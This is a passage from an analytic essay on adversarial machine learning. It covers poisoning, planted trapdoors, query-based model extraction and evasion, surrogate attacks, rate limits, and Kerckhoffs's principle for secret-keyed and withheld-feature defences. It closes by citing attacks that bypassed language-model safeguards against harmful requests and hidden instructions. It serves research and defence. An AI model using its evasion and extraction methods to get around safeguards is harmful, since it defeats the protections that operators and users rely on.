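Another of their experiments comes closer to the problem of an attacker who changes tactics. They retrained an older network, ResNet50, with patterned masks over half of its training images. It became much better at recognising objects behind masks, including masks with shapes it hadn't seen, but the improvement didn't carry over to masks in new colours. The training had helped against one family of attacks, and an attacker could avoid that defence by changing the colours.

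### When more examples increase the error

Chen and colleagues found cases in which more data makes an adversarially trained classifier worse, and so did a companion paper by the same group, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020). Both papers measure error on clean inputs, meaning inputs that no attacker has altered.

Min and colleagues use a two-class model like that of Schmidt and colleagues, but the attacker can be stronger than the signal. If a single feature has a signal of 1 and noise of 2, and ε = 1.5, the attacker can more than cancel the signal, so a learner trained against worst-case attacks should give the feature no weight. With few examples the learner may still use it, because the average it observes is often above 1.5 by chance. This happens in 31% of training sets with four examples, 16% with sixteen and fewer than 1% with a hundred.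 As the data accumulate, the learner drops the feature. Its loss on attacked inputs falls because the attacker can no longer exploit the feature, but its loss on clean inputs rises because the feature was useful there.

Min and colleagues' formula reverses the weight of such a feature, whereas this account sets it to zero. Zero scores better on the training objective they define, so their formula needs correcting. The harm from a strong attacker remains after the correction. They also claim that against a somewhat weaker attacker the clean loss falls, rises and falls again as data are added, but that no longer follows in this model. Their simulations that counted wrong answers instead of adding up scores did show a rise followed by a fall for such attackers.

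In a second example from the same paper, errors are wrong answers from the start. The inputs lie in a row of columns, each with a positive input slightly above a horizontal line and a negative input the same distance below it. The classifier draws a boundary through every column. Where it has no examples it uses the line itself, which separates the two inputs correctly, but the attacker can move an input by more than the distance between the pair. Once the learner has seen the positive input in a column, it moves the boundary down far enough to protect that input from any attack, which puts the clean negative input on the wrong side. Each new column in the training data adds an error of this kind, so clean error rises from zero towards 50%. Error on attacked inputs falls from 100% towards 50%, because the learner now protects one input in each column it has seen, where before it protected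 neither.

Chen and colleagues study a different quantity, the gap in clean loss between an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one trained on the same data. If ε exceeds the signal, the gap keeps growing as examples are added. If ε is smaller, the gap grows at first and later shrinks. With a signal of μ, it is certain to grow as long as

n < max { 3/2, 2 ln [1 / (1 − ε/μ)] } · (σ/μ)²

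For a signal of 1, noise of 2 and ε = 0.9, that means up to 18 examples. The paper uses the same faulty formula for the weights, and correcting it halves the gap without changing its direction. The gap can grow even while both classifiers improve, if the ordinary one improves faster.

These theorems only superficially resemble Sethi and colleagues' position. The damage happens during training, because the designer prepares for an attacker who can erase the difference between the classes. The clean error would be just as high if that attacker never appeared, and no attacker in either paper queries the deployed model or learns anything from it. A designer can avoid the damage by assuming a weaker attacker, but not by hiding the classifier or withholding features.

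The image results suggest that designers usually stay on the safe side of this threshold. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, robust accuracy and accuracy on untouched images both rose as the number of synthetic images grew. An attacker limited to changes of 3% of the brightness range can seldom make a horse look like a dog, so the classes remain distinct. The threshold could matter more in malware or spam detection, where attackers can make much larger changes, but neither paper tests those cases.

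### Examples that attackers supply

The arguments so far assume that none of the extra examples come from an attacker. A designer who collects examples from live traffic or the open web can't be sure of that, and an attacker who contributes some of them can poison the training data, as in Barreno and colleagues' example of the watch seller.

The earlier model with 10,000 features shows what volume can and can't do about this. Each feature of the class centre has a signal of 1, and the noise is 5. Suppose an attacker writes a fifth of the examples and places each one 5 units from the centre in every feature, towards the opposite class. These examples are no further from the centre than genuine ones usually are, but they all lean the same way. The average for each feature becomes

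0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 5) = 0

so the learner's estimate contains nothing but noise, whether it has a hundred examples or a million. If the attacker writes only 1% of them, the average falls from 1 to 0.95, which does little harm. More data reduces random error, but it reduces this error only if the attacker's share falls. An attacker who can submit a fixed number of messages loses influence as the collection grows, while one who can contribute as easily as everyone else keeps it.

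An attacker who wants a hidden weakness and doesn't care about the classifier's general accuracy may need to control only a small share of the training data. The attacker could use labelled images to plant a pattern that switches the classifier's answer, much as Shan and colleagues planted their trapdoors. Genuine examples don't contain the pattern, so adding more of them is unlikely to make the network unlearn it.

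Checking labels doesn't remove the problem either, because an expert would have correctly labelled the watch seller's first message harmless. A designer can instead limit who contributes, which reduces the number of examples, or generate synthetic examples from a small, checked collection. Generating examples gives outsiders no new opportunity to add anything, although the generator may reproduce any poisoned examples the checkers missed.

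## How much an attacker can learn by querying

An attacker who can't tamper with the training data can still query the finished classifier. Sethi and colleagues' case against informative models depends on what those queries reveal. If a model uses more features, each answer might reveal more, or there might just be more for an attacker to discover. In the second case, the attacker needs extra queries to get the extra information.

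### A limit on what the answers reveal

If a classifier only accepts or rejects, one query has two possible outcomes, two queries have four, and Q queries have at most 2^Q. An attacker can't tell two models apart if both would have given the same answers, so

number of models the attacker can tell apart ≤ 2^Q

An answer carries at most one bit of information, whatever the classifier and however many features it uses. Singling out one of M possible models therefore takes at least log₂ M queries in the worst case.

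Suppose inputs have 1,024 yes-or-no features, and the attacker knows that the classifier accepts the input of all ones and rejects the input of all zeros. If the classifier checks a single unknown feature, there are 1,024 possible rules. The attacker can set half of the features to 1 and the rest to 0, and the classifier's response shows which half contains the feature. Each query halves the remaining candidates, so ten queries are enough to find the feature.

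Now suppose the classifier requires every feature in some unknown subset to equal 1. There are 2^1,024 − 1 possible subsets, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,024 queries. Lowd and Meek point out that one query per feature is enough for rules of this kind. The attacker starts from the accepted input, changes one feature at a time, and notes which changes lead to a rejection. The subset rule contains about a hundred times as much information as the one-feature rule and takes about a hundred times as many queries to learn, because each answer reveals about one bit in both cases.

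Most real rules fall in between. If the attacker knows that the classifier requires exactly five of the 1,024 features, there are about nine trillion possibilities. The bound is 44 queries, and about 50 are enough, because the attacker can find each feature by repeatedly halving the set of candidates. The number of queries needed depends mainly on how many features the model uses and only slightly on how many it might have used.

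An answer can also carry much less than one bit. If the attacker is 99.9% sure that a query will fail, the answer carries about 0.01 bits on average. Lowd and Meek give an extreme example, a rule that accepts exactly two inputs. An attacker who knows one of them and wants the other can only guess, which may take up to 2^1,024 queries, although the rule can be written down in about 2,000 bits. The amount of information in a model therefore sets a minimum number of queries for extracting it, but the actual number can be far higher, depending on whether the attacker can find queries whose answers are hard to predict.

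### Evasion is cheaper than extraction

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a classifier, exactly or approximately, from its answers to an attacker's queries. Evasion requires only one input that gets past the classifier and still does what the attacker wants.

Evasion can take far fewer queries than extraction. Suppose we change the example so that the classifier accepts an input if any feature in an unknown subset equals 1. Learning the subset still takes 1,024 queries. But an attacker who wants to change as little as possible in the all-zeros input needs to find only one feature from the subset, which takes ten queries. The attacker sets half of the features to 1. If the classifier accepts the input, that half contains a feature from the subset, and if not, the other half does. The attacker then splits that half in the same way and repeats until one feature is left. Doubling the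 number of features to 2,048 doubles the number of queries needed for extraction but adds only one for evasion.

The counting bound doesn't protect against evasion because the same input can evade many different models, and the attacker doesn't need to tell those models apart. One exception is a classifier that requires every feature in the subset. The evasion with the fewest changes sets exactly those features to 1, so finding it means learning the whole rule. Even then, an attacker who accepts more changes than the minimum can avoid learning the rule. If the subset contains half of the features, the accepted input that the attacker started with needs only twice the minimum number of changes.

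Lowd and Meek proved that this gap exists for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. With yes-or-no features, even determining whether a given feature ever affects the answer can be computationally intractable. Yet their method always finds an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the number of features. They tested it on their Hotmail spam filters, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list.

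| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The median result was within 17% of the true minimum, and the worst was 50% above it. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, which made up 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

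Each filter had nearly 290,000 features. Under the counting bound, learning only whether each one counted for or against a message would take at least that many queries if the features were unrelated. But the attacker with a list of common words typically beat the maximum entropy filter with 10,000 queries. Naive Bayes took more than twice as many, which Lowd and Meek attribute to the larger weights in the maximum entropy filter. Both filters used the same features, so how the weights were distributed mattered more here than how many there were.

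In Lowd and Meek's good-word study, the benefit of querying fell off quickly. About 4,300 queries cut the number of words needed to beat the maximum entropy filter from 149 to 20, and about 69,000 cut it to 9. Against naive Bayes, similar numbers of queries cut it from 112 to 59 and then to 29. Lowd and Meek also trained a maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Each attack on it took 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

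### Curved boundaries

Few modern classifiers are linear. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the results to classifiers for which either the accepted or the rejected region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. For a linear classifier, both regions are convex. A detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of typical legitimate data has a convex accepted region.

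Suppose the rejected region is convex and the attacker's cost is the sum of the changes to each feature. If any input at a given cost passes, then some input that changes only one feature passes at the same cost. The attacker therefore only has to try moving each feature up or down, and can narrow down the cheapest successful change by repeated halving. With D features and L halving steps, Nelson and colleagues' method needs at most

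L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) · 2D

queries, where ⌈√L⌉ is the square root of L rounded up. If there are 1,024 features, the cost could be anywhere between 1 and 1,000, and the attacker wants to be within 2% of the minimum, then L is 9 and the total is about 14,000. No method can guarantee this result with fewer than 1,024.

The guarantee is much weaker when the accepted region is convex. Nelson and colleagues' method takes random samples from inside the region, and the number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. Before constant factors, that is about 100,000 queries for ten features and a million billion for 1,024. Theorists call this efficient because it is polynomial, but no spammer could send the larger number of messages. This is only an upper limit, so a better method may exist. Classifiers with a convex accepted region include those that draw a tight boundary around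 legitimate data, which Sethi and colleagues consider the most dangerous once an attacker gets through. Having an accepted input to start from does not make it easy to find the evasion that changes the attack least.

Extraction is harder still. Nelson and colleagues cite a proof that the number of queries needed to learn a general convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features. Their own algorithms avoid this by leaving most of the boundary unexplored.

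Evasion can become exponentially hard too, if the attacker is picky. Suppose the rejected region is convex and the attacker measures cost as straight-line distance. Getting within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum then takes at least

[ (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) ]^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. With 100 features, that is more than 10³⁷ queries to get within 10% of the minimum and about 1.3 million to get within a factor of two. An attacker who can live with slightly more than ten times the minimum only needs the one-feature tests.

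All these results assume that the attacker knows the features and can query any combination of values, and that the classifier stays the same throughout. A real spammer has to write an email that produces the desired values, which Nelson and colleagues acknowledge is generally difficult.

Evading a classifier is easier than extracting it, which weakens one part of Sethi and colleagues' argument. Working out every legitimate value for a "confident attack" is close to extraction, so it takes more queries with each additional feature. An attacker who only wants to evade the classifier has little reason to do this, although one who wants the attack to keep working after the classifier is retrained might. A spammer can avoid much of the work, though, by copying values from ordinary mail.

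### Confidence scores and explanations

The limit of one bit per answer applies only if the classifier gives nothing but a label. In 2016, the main commercial services for training and hosting models also returned precise confidence scores. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how much this gives away. For a logistic regression with weights w and a constant b, the score for an input x is

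confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Anyone who receives the score can reverse this formula to find w·x + b, which gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and b. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are usually enough to recover all of them exactly. For 1,024 features, that is 1,025 queries. The same number of accept-or-reject answers would barely be enough to learn which features an all-or-nothing rule requires.

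Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on two services and then extracted them by querying. Two logistic regressions on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and two decision trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At the lowest price Google then allowed model owners to charge, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the largest of these attacks would have cost about $2. When attackers saw only labels and no confidence scores, they needed up to 100 times as many queries, which would raise the cost of a $2 attack to as much as $200. Their copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

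An attacker can learn even more from a model that explains its decisions. A common way to explain a decision is to show the gradient, which lists how much the model's output would change if each feature changed slightly. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. One explanation therefore reveals all the weights, whether there are ten or a million, so a model with more weights reveals more per query.

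Milli and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. A network with d inputs and h hidden units has h(d + 1) parameters. Each query that returns an output and a gradient reveals d + 1 numbers, so an attacker needs at least h queries. Their method needs about h log h. For a network with 784 inputs and 50 hidden units, the minimum is 50 queries with gradients, compared with about 39,000 with outputs alone. In experiments on digits and small photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries by orders of magnitude, even when the attacker didn't know what type of model it was.

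A bank that tells customers which factors led to a refusal gives them a rough version of a gradient. It may have good reasons to do so, or a legal duty. But a designer worried about leakage would probably gain more from limiting explanations than from removing features, since a simple model with detailed explanations is easier to extract than a complicated one that outputs only yes or no.

### Extracting neural networks from labels alone

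Since 2020, cryptographers have treated neural networks somewhat like ciphers, with the weights as the secret key. Their methods work on networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The decision boundary of such a network is made of flat pieces and bends wherever a unit switches on or off. An attacker who finds enough of these bends can work out the first layer's weights, then use them to find the next layer's, and so on.

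The early attacks required exact output scores. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues presented a method that uses only labels and argued that the work it requires grows polynomially with the number of units and layers. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo found that this isn't always true. Some units in trained networks are almost always on, so they produce almost no bends to find. The number of queries needed to see such a unit switch grows exponentially with depth, and leaving the unit out introduces errors that stop the attack from continuing to later layers.

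Ito and colleagues got around the problem by inferring the combined effect of these units from the next layer. The copy behaves like the original as long as the units stay on. It may not have the original weights, but an attacker doesn't need those to predict the classifier's answers.

So far, the demonstrations have used networks far smaller than those that companies deploy. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole process on networks that classify digits or pictures of clothing, with 16 units in each of four or six hidden layers. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of labels. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports experiments on a network with four hidden layers of 64 units and on a version of LeNet-5, a small image classifier from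 the 1990s. Deeper networks are harder to extract in this way.

An attacker who only wants a good imitation has an easier option. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a result by Vorobeychik and Li that an attacker can efficiently reverse-engineer a classifier if a designer can learn it efficiently. The attacker can use the deployed classifier to label examples and then train a copy on them, much as the designer trained the original. The designer's effort is therefore a rough guide to the attacker's. A filter trained on half a million labelled messages might take a comparable number of queries to imitate closely, so complexity makes a classifier harder both to train and to imitate.

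### Attacks prepared on a surrogate

Some attackers don't query the target at all. They collect similar data, train a surrogate model, find inputs that fool the surrogate, and hope that these also fool the target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied when this works. For a small change of length ε, they showed that the harm to the target is approximately

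increase in loss = ε · S · R

The loss measures how wrong the target's answer is. S is the size of the target's gradient, or how sharply its loss changes with the input. R measures how well the surrogate's gradient lines up with the target's, and equals 1 if they point in the same direction. A defender can reduce S by training a smoother model, while R depends on how good the attacker's surrogate is.

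Demontis and colleagues tested this on pictures of the digits 8 and 9. For each of several learning methods, they trained a more complex and a less complex version, with similar accuracy on ordinary images. An attacker who knew the model could always evade the more complex version more easily. The less complex versions made better surrogates on average, because they captured the general pattern without the irregularities of one training set. Surrogates trained on about 1,200 images did nearly as well as those trained on 5,900, the number used for the target.

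The results were similar for Android malware detectors with 5,000 features, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but remove none. Random forests were an exception. Small changes across a whole image fooled them easily, but they were much harder to fool when the attacker could change only a few features.

These findings seem to support Sethi and colleagues, but "complexity" has a narrower meaning here. The two versions of each model had the same features and training examples, and for most methods they differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights or other sharp responses. A stronger penalty also seems to be why one of Lowd and Meek's filters was harder to beat. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing complexity across learning methods, and in their tests nonlinear classifiers tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones. So the results are a reason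 to prefer smooth models, but not necessarily models with fewer features. The attacker never queried the target, so these attacks didn't involve leakage and limiting queries would not have stopped them.

### How defenders can make queries expensive

An attacker with unlimited queries could eventually learn the whole subset rule in the 1,024-feature example. But the defender usually decides how many queries an attacker can send and what each one costs.

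Besides withholding confidence scores, the defender can give deliberately unreliable answers. Attackers can largely overcome these by repeating their queries, as the simulated attacker did against Sethi and colleagues' randomised ensemble. Adding errors only near the decision boundary affects few users, but Lowd and Meek point out that it may show the attacker where the boundary is.

Limiting the number of queries is simpler. If each account can send 150 messages a day, an attacker with one account needs 27 days to send 4,013 queries, and more than two years to send the 119,000 in a typical dictionary attack on the maximum entropy filter. With a thousand accounts, the dictionary attack takes less than a day. Lowd and Meek note that much of the probing in their good-word attacks can run in parallel. How well a rate limit works therefore depends on how well the defender can stop people from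 opening many accounts.

The defender can also look for signs of probing. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, argue that anomaly detection can catch attackers who query a classifier to reverse-engineer it, and that an attacker is less likely to know the details of the detector than those of the classifier. Of the attacks described above, extraction with random inputs produces queries that look nothing like normal traffic, while a search for good words produces thousands of messages that differ by a word or two. Nelson and colleagues mention that an attacker's intentions are easier to infer if the search starts from the message the attacker wants to send. Attackers can hide their probes by mixing them with ordinary traffic, as the simulated attacker did in Sethi and Kantardzic's streaming test, but that slows them down.

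Bans change the arithmetic more than rate limits do. Suppose that the defender closes an account after its first rejected query, and that the attacker can afford to lose r accounts. The attacker can then receive at most r rejections, which rules out most of the 2^Q possible sequences of answers:

number of models the attacker can tell apart ≤ C(Q, 0) + C(Q, 1) + … + C(Q, r)

Here C(Q, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the Q queries fail. For the rule with one unknown feature out of 1,024, the minimum number of queries is:

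| Accounts the attacker can lose | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 10 | 10 |

A ban is very effective against someone with a single account, but much less so against someone with two or three.

Richer rules can protect a classifier better. If the classifier requires 500 features, the attacker has to see at least 500 rejections to identify them all. Confirming that a feature is required takes an input that is rejected only because that feature is missing, and no single query can do this for two features. The attacker therefore loses an account for each required feature, no matter how many accepted queries it sends. This reverses Sethi and colleagues' advice, at least for rules of this type, because adding required features makes the model harder to learn. Adding features doesn't help if the rule accepts any input with at least one legitimate-looking feature.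 If all 1,024 features count, the attacker can test them one by one without ever being rejected.

Strict bans also punish legitimate users. Lowd and Meek's filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail. If errors were independent and one blocked message closed an account, a normal sender would have an 88% chance of losing their account within 20 messages. The defender could wait for several rejections before closing an account, but that would let attackers make several mistakes per account without being banned. The defender can't enforce bans or rate limits at all if the classifier runs on the attacker's own computer, as an antivirus program does, because the attacker can query it offline.

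When the defender controls access, the attacker's time is also limited, because old answers become less reliable as the classifier changes. Suppose an attacker has one account with 150 queries a day, and the defender retrains the filter every month. That allows 4,500 queries for each version. On the maximum entropy filter, this would be enough for the good-word attack that used fewer queries and found a list of 20 words, but far less than the 69,000 queries needed to find the list of 9. Retraining on similar mail may leave many weights almost unchanged, so the attacker could probably carry some knowledge over to the next month. Even with these limits, the attacker would learn enough to get spam through long before learning everything the filter contains.

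## Kerckhoffs's principle and withheld features

Rate limits and bans only slow down an attacker who learns from queries. Withheld features could do more, because no query to the deployed model reveals what the hidden model has learned. But a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance seems to violate Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates back to the military telegraph.

The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published the principle in 1883 in *La Cryptographie Militaire*, as the second of six requirements for a good cipher. It states that the system must not need secrecy, so that an enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern form in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, in which security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that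 people often forget the third requirement, that the correspondents can change the key at will. Kerckhoffs accepted the use of secrets, but he wanted the secret to be one that users could replace after losing it.

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) turned the rule into a mathematical assumption, that the enemy knows the system. The enemy knows every transformation the system might apply to a message and how likely each one is, but not which one the sender chose. For example, the enemy knows that a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, but not which of the 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible keys the sender used. A system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy knows as much as the intended reader. If the enemy isn't sure what type of cipher the sender used, Shannon counts the type as part of the key.

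### Why cryptographers hide only the key

Shannon called the assumption that the enemy knows the system pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because an enemy will eventually find out how a system works. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes the security researcher Steven Bellovin, who had heard from a former official that one US government security centre routinely assumed that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

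A stolen key is also much easier to replace than a stolen design. Schneier (2002) argues in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* that an algorithm that has to stay secret is part of the key, and that every additional secret makes a system more fragile. *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from CERIAS, a computer security centre at Purdue University, adds that an attacker who works out a secret design may keep quiet and exploit it for a long time before anyone repairs it.

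The computer scientist Ed Felten gave a further reason in a comment on that essay. A designer can calculate the odds that an attacker will guess a random key. At a billion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10²² years. Nobody can calculate the odds that an attacker will guess the algorithm.

But a large number of keys isn't enough by itself. With Shannon's letter-replacing cipher, about 50 letters of intercepted text usually leave only one plausible solution, because English is so repetitive that every letter rules out many keys. A classifier's answers narrow down the possible models in the same way.

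Secrecy can still be useful. Bellovin saw nothing wrong with hiding a design that would be secure anyway, since this gives the enemy one more obstacle. British codebreakers were held up for a time because they didn't know how the German Enigma machine's keyboard was wired to its rotors. CERIAS points out that obscurity increases an attacker's work and may expose the attacker, who has to probe the system to get past it. Sethi and colleagues want similar benefits from withheld features. CERIAS still advises against making secrecy the main protection.

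Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check a hidden design. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, write that open analysis of ciphers has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that their designers had missed. Schneier thinks publication is worthwhile when there are experts willing to examine the design and others on the same side who can learn from it. Cryptography meets both conditions, but he doubts that missile guidance does. He also describes airline security as a system with dozens of secrets that can't be reduced to a single key. One of those secrets is a classifier, the set of rules for choosing which passengers to search.

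### What could serve as a classifier's key

Sethi and colleagues cite both Kerckhoffs and Mrdovic and Perunicic's *Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection* (2008) for the rule that a defender should always assume the adversary knows the system. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give similar advice to anyone testing a defence in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They allow the defender a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it through queries. Fresh random numbers for every input can qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should be can find the vector by subtraction.

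Most parts of a classifier fail at least one of these conditions. The random seed used in training is easy to change, but the attacker may not need it. Demontis and colleagues prepared effective attacks on a target using surrogates trained on separate data. The classifier's answers leak information about its weights, which may change little in retraining. Training data are hard to replace, and an attacker can often collect something similar. Even fresh randomness gives limited protection, because an attacker can repeat each query.

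The number of ways to withhold features is a poor guide to how long the choice will stay secret, because an attacker can test each feature separately. There are about eight trillion ways to withhold half of the 46 features in the phishing data, far too many to try one by one. But a four-digit lock also has 10,000 combinations, and if it clicks whenever a digit is right, a thief needs at most 40 tries to open it.

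### Whether withheld features pass the test

Sethi and colleagues write that hiding the importance of features is "not in direct violation" of Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacker knows that all the features exist and can set any of them in a query, so the defender hides only the importance of some of them. Sethi and Kantardzic make the same argument for Predict-Detect.

Sethi and colleagues state a weaker version of the principle than Kerckhoffs did. They say security shouldn't rely "solely" on information the attacker lacks, whereas Kerckhoffs wanted a system to stay secure even if the attacker knew everything except a replaceable key. By his standard, the defence should still work against an attacker who has read both papers. Sethi and colleagues describe the defender as misleading the adversary into thinking that some features are unimportant, but this attacker won't be misled and will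 suspect that the hidden model uses any feature the deployed model ignores.

The ignored features are fairly easy to find. Suppose the deployed model adds up 23 of the 46 phishing features and ignores the rest. The attacker takes one accepted and one rejected input and tries mixtures of the two, halving the gap each time. After about ten queries, the attacker has an accepted input very close to the decision boundary. The attacker then raises and lowers each of its features separately, which takes at most 92 queries. If neither change leads to a rejection, the model probably ignores that feature. The whole search takes about 100 queries, and the simulated attacker in the experiments had 1,000. The search would take more queries if the model votes or has a curved boundary, and a feature with a very small weight might look ignored when it isn't.

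The attacker can't tell withheld features from useless ones using these queries, but doesn't need to, because copying the legitimate value of a useless feature usually does no harm.

An attacker may be able to work out Predict-Detect's feature split without any queries. Predict-Detect ranks the features and assigns them in turn, so each training set produces only one possible split. In Shannon's terms, this is a system with one key. An attacker with similar data could rank the features and get much the same split, with mistakes mainly where two features have nearly equal scores. In the experiment that withheld a random half of the features, an attacker could not have predicted the split but could still have found it by testing one feature at a time.

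Queries can't reveal how legitimate data look on the withheld features. But in the two-feature example, a single legitimate input would show the attacker that (1, 1) is the input to copy. Similarly, if an attacker in the phishing example copied all the withheld values from a genuine web page, the hidden model would probably accept the attack about as often as it accepts genuine pages. The two models would then disagree little more than usual, so there would be no alarm.

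The strength of the defence therefore depends on how hard it is to get legitimate examples. A phisher can visit a bank's real login page, and a malware author can download ordinary programs. Someone using a stolen card may not know what its owner normally buys, so withheld features based on the owner's purchase history could stay secret. The bank would have to protect that history from theft, and couldn't replace it if it were stolen.

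Copying also has to leave the attack working. An attacker can't change what Tong and colleagues would call a conserved feature without breaking the attack, even after learning that the feature matters. The designer therefore gains little by hiding such a feature and could instead use it in the deployed model to block attacks directly. Hiding helps most with features that are possible but difficult to fake. An attacker who doesn't know which of them the hidden model checks has to fake them all, and gets no immediate feedback on mistakes.

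### Replacing a lost secret

If a key leaks, a cryptographer can pick another at random, and the old key reveals nothing about the new one. Withheld features are harder to replace because, as Sethi and Kantardzic concede, reshuffling the features exposes some of the withheld ones.

Their own data suggest how soon a defender would run out of fresh features. They split the features in each of five security datasets into as many separate groups as possible while keeping a model trained on any one group reasonably accurate.

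| Data | Features | Groups, if accuracy may fall by 5% | Groups, if accuracy may fall by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | 26 | 5 | 9 |
| Phishing | 46 | 2 | 3 |
| Network intrusions | 122 | 2 | 4 |
| Spam | 499 | 6 | 10 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 499 | 7 | 10 |

Sethi and Kantardzic reasonably present these figures as evidence that splitting features in two is a cautious choice. But a defender who deployed a new group after each attack would expose every phishing feature within two or three rounds, and even the spam filters would run out of new groups after ten. The defender could reuse old groups, but a patient attacker would already know them.

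Withheld features do better on the other condition, that queries can't extract the secret, though the defender's reactions can still leak some information. Suppose an attacker runs one campaign that copies a certain group of features and another that doesn't. If the defender retrains only after the second campaign, those features probably matter. This method would be slow and noisy because each campaign yields about one bit, and each failed campaign costs the attacker money.

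A version closer to Kerckhoffs's principle would choose the split at random and assume that attackers know a hidden model exists. To measure its strength, the designer could give a simulated attacker the full design and a few hundred legitimate examples, then count how many attacks the hidden model still flags. Neither paper includes this test.

### Classifiers with an explicit key

Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010) built a secret key into *KIDS*, a classifier that learns what normal network traffic looks like. The key is a set of characters that divides the contents of each message into "words". Without it, an attacker can't tell which words the system will extract, or whether an attack will look normal. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) found that an attacker who gets feedback on queries can easily recover the key with a small number of them.

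Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) applied the idea to images in *Bridging Machine Learning and Cryptography in Defence Against Adversarial Attacks*. Their system scrambles images with the same secret key during training and classification. Citing Kerckhoffs, they kept only the key secret and assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can observe the classifier's outputs. If the key is an ordering of the 784 pixels in a small image, there are about 10¹⁹³⁰ possible keys. The system resisted the standard attacks they tried.

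AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) reported even stronger results in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used to test adversarial training, their best model correctly classified about 92% of unmodified images and about 91% of attacked ones. The best publicly ranked model without a key reaches about 75% on attacked images, but this comparison favors the keyed model because its attackers lack the key, whereas the ordinary model's attackers know all its weights.

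Without the key, an attacker can't calculate which small changes to an image will raise the classifier's error, but can still submit changed images and keep the changes that help, because the system scrambles every submitted image itself. In a follow-up paper, AprilPyone and Kiya acknowledged that keyed defences were not effective enough against attacks of this kind. They proposed taking a vote among several models with different keys, and reported that attacks then succeeded less than 9% of the time.

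These systems have too many possible keys for an attacker to guess, and a key can be replaced by retraining the model. Their weakness is that attackers can query the keyed model and see its output. In Predict-Detect, attackers never see the hidden model's output, but they can learn part of its secret from ordinary legitimate data. A designer could combine the two approaches by giving the hidden model a random key, but this would not stop an attacker who closely copies genuine examples, because the copies look legitimate under any key.

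### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

The strongest practical argument for Kerckhoffs's principle is the number of published defences that worked only until someone designed an attack for them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods of detecting altered images. Some caught attackers who didn't know a detector was present, but all ten failed when the attacker knew about the detector and searched for images that would fool both it and the classifier. This result is a warning for Predict-Detect in particular, because its simulated attacker didn't know about the hidden model.

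*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference. Seven relied on making it hard for an attacker to calculate useful changes to an input. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported attacks that defeated thirteen more defences, although most of the designers had tried to test against attackers who adapt.

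Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They bypassed twelve recent defences against harmful requests and hidden instructions, with attack success rates above 90% for most. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

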